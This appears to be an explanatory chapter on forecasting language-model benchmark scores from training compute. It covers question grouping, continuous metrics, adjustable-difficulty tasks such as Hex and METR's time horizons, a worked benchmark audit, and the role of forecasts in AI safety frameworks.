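Including questions of widely varying difficulty makes a benchmark's score rise more smoothly with compute, even if the ability to answer each question appears abruptly. Suppose models always fail a question below a certain amount of training compute and always answer it correctly above that amount. If the thresholds of 500 questions are spread evenly over five tenfold increases in compute, each tenfold increase adds 100 correct answers and raises the score by 20 percentage points. If all the thresholds fall within one tenfold increase,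 the score rises from 0% to 100% over that increase.

However, the steady total doesn't predict which question the model will solve next. A developer worried about one dangerous skill needs a series of easier and harder tasks that all require that skill, rather than a broad average. If the skill has a single threshold, scores on even this series won't rise until a model crosses it.

### Grouping questions by how they scale

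Models can improve at very different rates on different questions in the same benchmark, so Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, use a five-step procedure that sorts the questions into groups before forecasting. They forecast from compute rather than training loss because models with the same loss did not always score the same in their experiments, which is at odds with what Du and colleagues found.

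1. Each small model answers every question 100 times at each of three neighbouring checkpoints. This gives every question a list of pass rates, ordered from the smallest model to the largest.
2. The researchers set aside questions that no small model ever solved. A clustering algorithm groups the rest by the similarity of their lists. Each group must have at least ten questions, and questions that don't fit any group count as outliers.
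3. They fit a curve of pass rate against compute to each group.
4. They drop groups whose curves barely rise or level off too low. The remaining groups form the predictable subset.
5. They extend the remaining curves to the planned model's compute, average them, and convert the result into a score on the full benchmark.

The curve in the third step is

$$y(C) = g + (1-g)\,e^{-aC^{-b}-c}$$

where $g$ is the score from guessing, $a$ and $b$ determine how the score rises with compute, and $c$ limits how high it can go. They keep a group only if $a > 1$, $b > 0.1$ and $c$ is between 0 and 1. With no credit for guessing, a $c$ of 1 would mean that the score could never exceed 37%.

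Like $p^L$ for whole answers, this formula gives the wrong score when applied to an average over easy and hard questions, so it works best when the questions in a group are similar.

In the last step, the researchers plot the small models' scores on the full benchmark against their scores on the predictable subset. They draw a smooth curve through these points and two fixed points, since a model that scores 0% or 100% on the subset should get the same score on the full benchmark. They also add a point for Qwen2-72B, a public model from Alibaba, to guide the upper part of the curve.

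### How well the grouping worked

Xu and colleagues used eight models of 122 million to 12 billion parameters to forecast the scores of a 70-billion-parameter target model on eight benchmarks. The target had 27 times the compute of the largest of the smaller models. The table gives the errors in percentage points. The last row, calculated from the published scores, gives the errors from predicting that the target would score the same as Qwen2-72B.

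| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Loss first, then score | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| One curve in compute for each benchmark | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Grouping, without Qwen2-72B | 2.65 | 4.98 |
| Grouping, with Qwen2-72B | 1.55 | 2.68 |
| Copying Qwen2-72B's scores | 2.62 | 5.96 |

The full method was clearly the best, but without the outside model its advantage over a single curve was less than half a point, and on average it did no better than copying Qwen2-72B's scores. The forecast therefore benefited from a public model much like the target, which a developer training a model stronger than any other would not have.

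The grouping may also have used information about the target. Xu and colleagues write that they left the 70-billion-parameter model out of the grouping. However, there were only eight small models, and an appendix describes a list of nine pass rates for each question without explaining the ninth.

Errors were larger when the target differed more from the small models. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the average error was 3.11 points and the largest was 8.11. For this test, the researchers reused groups based on models without this design. In another test, they trained all the models further on high-quality text, and the average error for the 70-billion-parameter model was 2.18 points.

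The method also needs about 18 million answers from each small model, because it uses 300 answers to each of the roughly 61,000 questions in the eight benchmarks. Xu and colleagues say it works poorly for target models of around 10 billion parameters, because smaller models fail too many questions. They did not apply it to multiple-choice tests scored by comparing the probabilities of the options.

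### What selection can throw away

The predictable subset contained 94% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, 77% in MATH and 53% in BBH. Xu and colleagues suggest judging a benchmark's quality by this share. They recommend that benchmark builders screen out or supplement the unpredictable groups, and include a minimum number of questions at each level of difficulty.

Screening out questions could remove the most important ones. On MATH, many of the excluded questions were hard ones that even the 12-billion-parameter model almost never solved. Developers would most want a stronger model to answer these questions, which also leave room for scores to rise as models improve. On BBH, the excluded questions were spread across all levels of difficulty, and scores on some of them went up and down with little overall improvement. Dropping those is easier to defend, although a skill that doesn't improve with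 scale may still be worth knowing about. Adding easier questions of the same kind is the safer part of the advice because it removes nothing from the test.

Selecting questions for smooth scaling can also produce smooth curves where there is no real trend. If five models' pass rates on a question were in random order, they would have a 1 in 120 chance of rising at every step. Someone who searched 12,000 such questions would find about 100 where the pass rate rose every time, but the next model's scores on those questions would still be random. To guard against this, evaluators can select questions using one set of models and test the forecast on another.

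A real trend can also stop holding, as happened in competition mathematics, where post-training kept raising the best attainable scores. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reports that the best score after post-training rises much more consistently with compute than the scores of pretrained models do. Among pretrained models from different families, those with more compute often score lower than those with less. Forecasters may therefore do better to predict the best score attainable with a given compute budget than the score of a particular model.

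### A continuous score beside accuracy

Publishers can make a benchmark easier to forecast, without changing its questions, by reporting a continuous score as well as accuracy. The format of the questions affects how smooth that score is. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested three formats on MMLU, using models trained with $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP. For each format, they measured the share of variation in the loss on correct answers explained by scale ($R^2$) and the highest accuracy any model reached.

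| Format | $R^2$ with scale | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt lists the options, and the model picks a letter | 0.28 | 82.0% |
| The prompt omits the options, and the evaluator compares full answers | 0.68 | 57.7% |
| The prompt lists the options, and the evaluator compares each letter together with its full answer | 0.61 | 81.3% |

The third format keeps nearly all the accuracy of the first and most of the regularity of the second. This is an easy improvement, but the researchers looked for formats with smooth curves, so the $R^2$ could be lower on a new set of models.

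Even a smooth average can combine groups of questions that improve at different rates. Held and colleagues compare two groups by dividing one loss by the other, which gives another power law:

$$G(C) = \gamma\,C^{\Delta\beta}$$

Here $\gamma$ reflects the initial gap, and $\Delta\beta$ is negative if the gap narrows as compute grows. With one set of training data, the loss on MMLU's humanities questions was 29% higher than on its science and mathematics questions at $10^{18}$ FLOP, but only 3% higher at $10^{20}$ FLOP, according to the fitted trend. A forecaster who extrapolated only the average would miss this change, so it makes sense to publish the continuous score for each group as well.

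The usual objection to a continuous score is that it can improve without the model becoming more useful, as Min's HellaSwag results showed. The publisher should therefore report it alongside accuracy, so that they can check with each new generation of models whether the two still rise together.

### Tasks with adjustable difficulty

If a task's difficulty is adjustable, evaluators can test weak models on easy versions and strong models on hard ones. Jones (2021) did this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* using Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A larger board makes the game harder without changing its rules. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method of learning through self-play, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training.

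The networks played one another, and Jones converted the results to Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. He set perfect play at zero, so weaker players have negative ratings. On a board of width $b$, the best rating reached with compute $C$ starts at the level of random play, then rises along roughly

$$\text{Elo} = 510\,\log_{10} C - 430\,b - 4400$$

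until it reaches zero. Ten times the compute adds about 500 points. Adding one row and column costs 430 points, which takes $10^{430/510}$, or about seven times, the compute to make up. Perfect play on a 9×9 board therefore takes about 340 times as much compute as on a 6×6 board.

Jones then fitted the law only to smaller boards and used it to predict results on larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error fell exponentially as he added board sizes to the fit. Unlike a model ladder, this method extrapolates to harder problems as well as to more compute.

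The rating also has several of the properties in the table. It is continuous, and it has no floor that hides differences between weak players, because they can play one another. Perfect play sets a ceiling, but the designer can raise it by enlarging the board.

Jones found no amount of compute or board size at which performance jumped, as it might have if the networks had suddenly discovered a key idea. He cautions that this may be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. Neumann and Gros found that playing strength grows with compute in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). This finding supports the trend with compute, but doesn't test whether results on easy versions of a game predict results on hard ones.

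Designers can adjust the difficulty of some language tasks in a similar way. They can increase the number of digits in a sum, steps in a logic puzzle or files a program has to change, and a computer can generate as many sums and puzzles as needed. For existing problems that come with worked solutions, designers can also vary the difficulty by giving hints. But the tasks that are easiest to adjust are often artificial. A model may get better at ten-step puzzles without getting better at planning a project, so designers have to check whether improvement on the adjustable task matches improvement on real work.

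### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its measure of difficulty. People attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and the time they need becomes each task's length $t$. A model's 50% time horizon $h$ is the length at which it has an even chance of success on the fitted curve

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

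where $\sigma$ is a sigmoid and $\beta$ determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The measure puts very weak and very strong models on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks it for models released since 2019.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which reports on an article in MIT Technology Review, the original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months. Like other forecasts based on release date, this trend doesn't predict what a developer would achieve with twice the compute.

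The time horizon also becomes harder to measure when a test runs out of hard tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models had nearly saturated the expanded set. In March, METR (2026) reported that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in the fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less.

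This sensitivity follows from the formula. Suppose a model solves 90% of tasks that take people 16 hours, and the set has nothing much longer. Its horizon then lies beyond the data and depends on the assumed slope, $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.6, success falls to 50% after another 3.7 doublings, which puts the horizon at about 200 hours. If $\beta$ is 0.8, the same answers from the model give a horizon of about 107 hours, just over half as long.

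METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026 and presented results on capabilities that could speed up AI research. According to the full title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

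Adding longer tasks gives scores room to rise again, but these tasks are expensive because someone has to complete them or estimate how long they would take. Open-ended tasks also need people to judge the results. A test designer may therefore have to choose between tasks that a computer can check, which give a long, smooth scaling curve, and tasks closer to research, which give a rougher one.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven scale of difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone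 who builds a test with adjustable difficulty should likewise check that equal changes in the setting make equal differences to models.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% after an adjustment for people's failed attempts, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

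The doubling time doesn't change because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling it would shift a predicted date by about five months. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler notes that stronger people may have worked on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but could not test this with the available data.

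A steady trend on a test may not match progress in real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the METR trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and argues that the trend greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. The length of tasks that AI could complete at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. Naam attributes much of the gap to task selection, since tests tend to use tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

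Four months at one company is a short record, and staff may give AI harder tasks as the models improve. Still, comparing test scores with how well models do real work is the right kind of check. If the two stop moving together, a precise forecast of the test score becomes less useful, even if the score scales smoothly.

### Auditing a 500-question benchmark

In an invented example, a developer is deciding whether to rely on a benchmark of 500 questions. Models generate the answers, and the floor is zero. The developer wants to forecast scores at 100 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Before looking at any results, the developer decides to accept an error of at most 5 points.

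The developer trains five models with the same recipe, spaced evenly from $10^{19}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP, and holds out two larger models for the backtest. Each model answers every question 20 times, and its score is the share of correct answers. The developer fits a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute to the five small models' scores.

| Training compute (FLOP) | $10^{19}$ | $10^{20}$ | $10^{21}$ | $10^{22}$ (held out) | $10^{23}$ (held out) |
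|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 questions, measured | 2.7% | 8.3% | 23.1% | 47% | 70% |
| All 500 questions, forecast | – | – | – | 50% | 77% |
| 380 questions, measured | 3.5% | 10.9% | 30.5% | 61% | 85% |
| 380 questions, forecast | – | – | – | 60% | 84% |

On the full test, the forecast is 3 points too high at 10 times the compute and 7 points too high at 100 times. Under the rule chosen in advance, the developer rejects the benchmark for forecasts at 100 times the compute, though it may still be usable at 10 times.

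The next step is to look for the cause. Randomness in the small models' answers adds a standard error of at most about 1 point to the forecast at $10^{23}$ FLOP. With one answer per question instead of 20, that error could be about 5 points, which would have made the audit nearly useless. Training noise matters more. If repeated runs with different seeds show that each small model's log-odds vary by about 0.1, the forecast has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a miss of 7 points is possible by chance but unlikely.

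A better explanation may be the 120 questions that none of the small models ever solved. The fitted curve implied that the largest model would solve about 65 of them, but it solved only 27. When the developer refits the curve to the other 380 questions, both forecasts are within about a point of the measured scores.

It is better to keep all 500 questions and forecast the two parts separately, because deleting the 120 would make the benchmark very predictable but remove its hardest part. The forecast for the 380 questions is 84%, or 319 correct answers. The small models' results give no information about the other 120, so the total could be anywhere from 319 to 439, or 64% to 88%. That range is too wide for many decisions, but the developer could narrow it by adding easier versions of the 120 questions.

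The close match on the 380 questions isn't yet a fair backtest, because the developer divided the test after seeing the first forecast fail. With the same training noise, the standard error would be about 2.6 points, so an error of 1 point was partly luck. The developer should check the same division and formula, unchanged, on another large model, and repeat the audit if the training data, architecture or post-training changes.

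### Forecasts in safety frameworks

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks, in which they describe the safeguards they will put in place as their models become more capable. Schaeffer and colleagues cite these frameworks when they argue that predictable scaling is crucial for decisions about development and deployment. The citations don't show that any of these companies made a safeguard depend on a forecast score.

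A more recent case concerns measuring whether AI research has reached the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. She based this on her reading of the policy and of a METR investigation at the company. In that investigation, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

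Cotra compared the threshold with past progress, not a forecast. This is only one threshold in one company's policy, so whether any developer's current framework relies on forecast scores is still unconfirmed.

A framework that did use forecasts would need to account for their error when setting thresholds. Suppose a developer must have extra safeguards ready for any model that scores above 50% on a test of a dangerous skill, and the forecast for the next model is 40%. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 5 points, the chance of crossing the threshold is about 2%. If the standard error is 10 points, the chance is about 16%, and the developer would have good reason to prepare the safeguards before training begins. The developer would still have to test the finished model, since post-training or a better scaffold could raise its score above the ladder's forecast.
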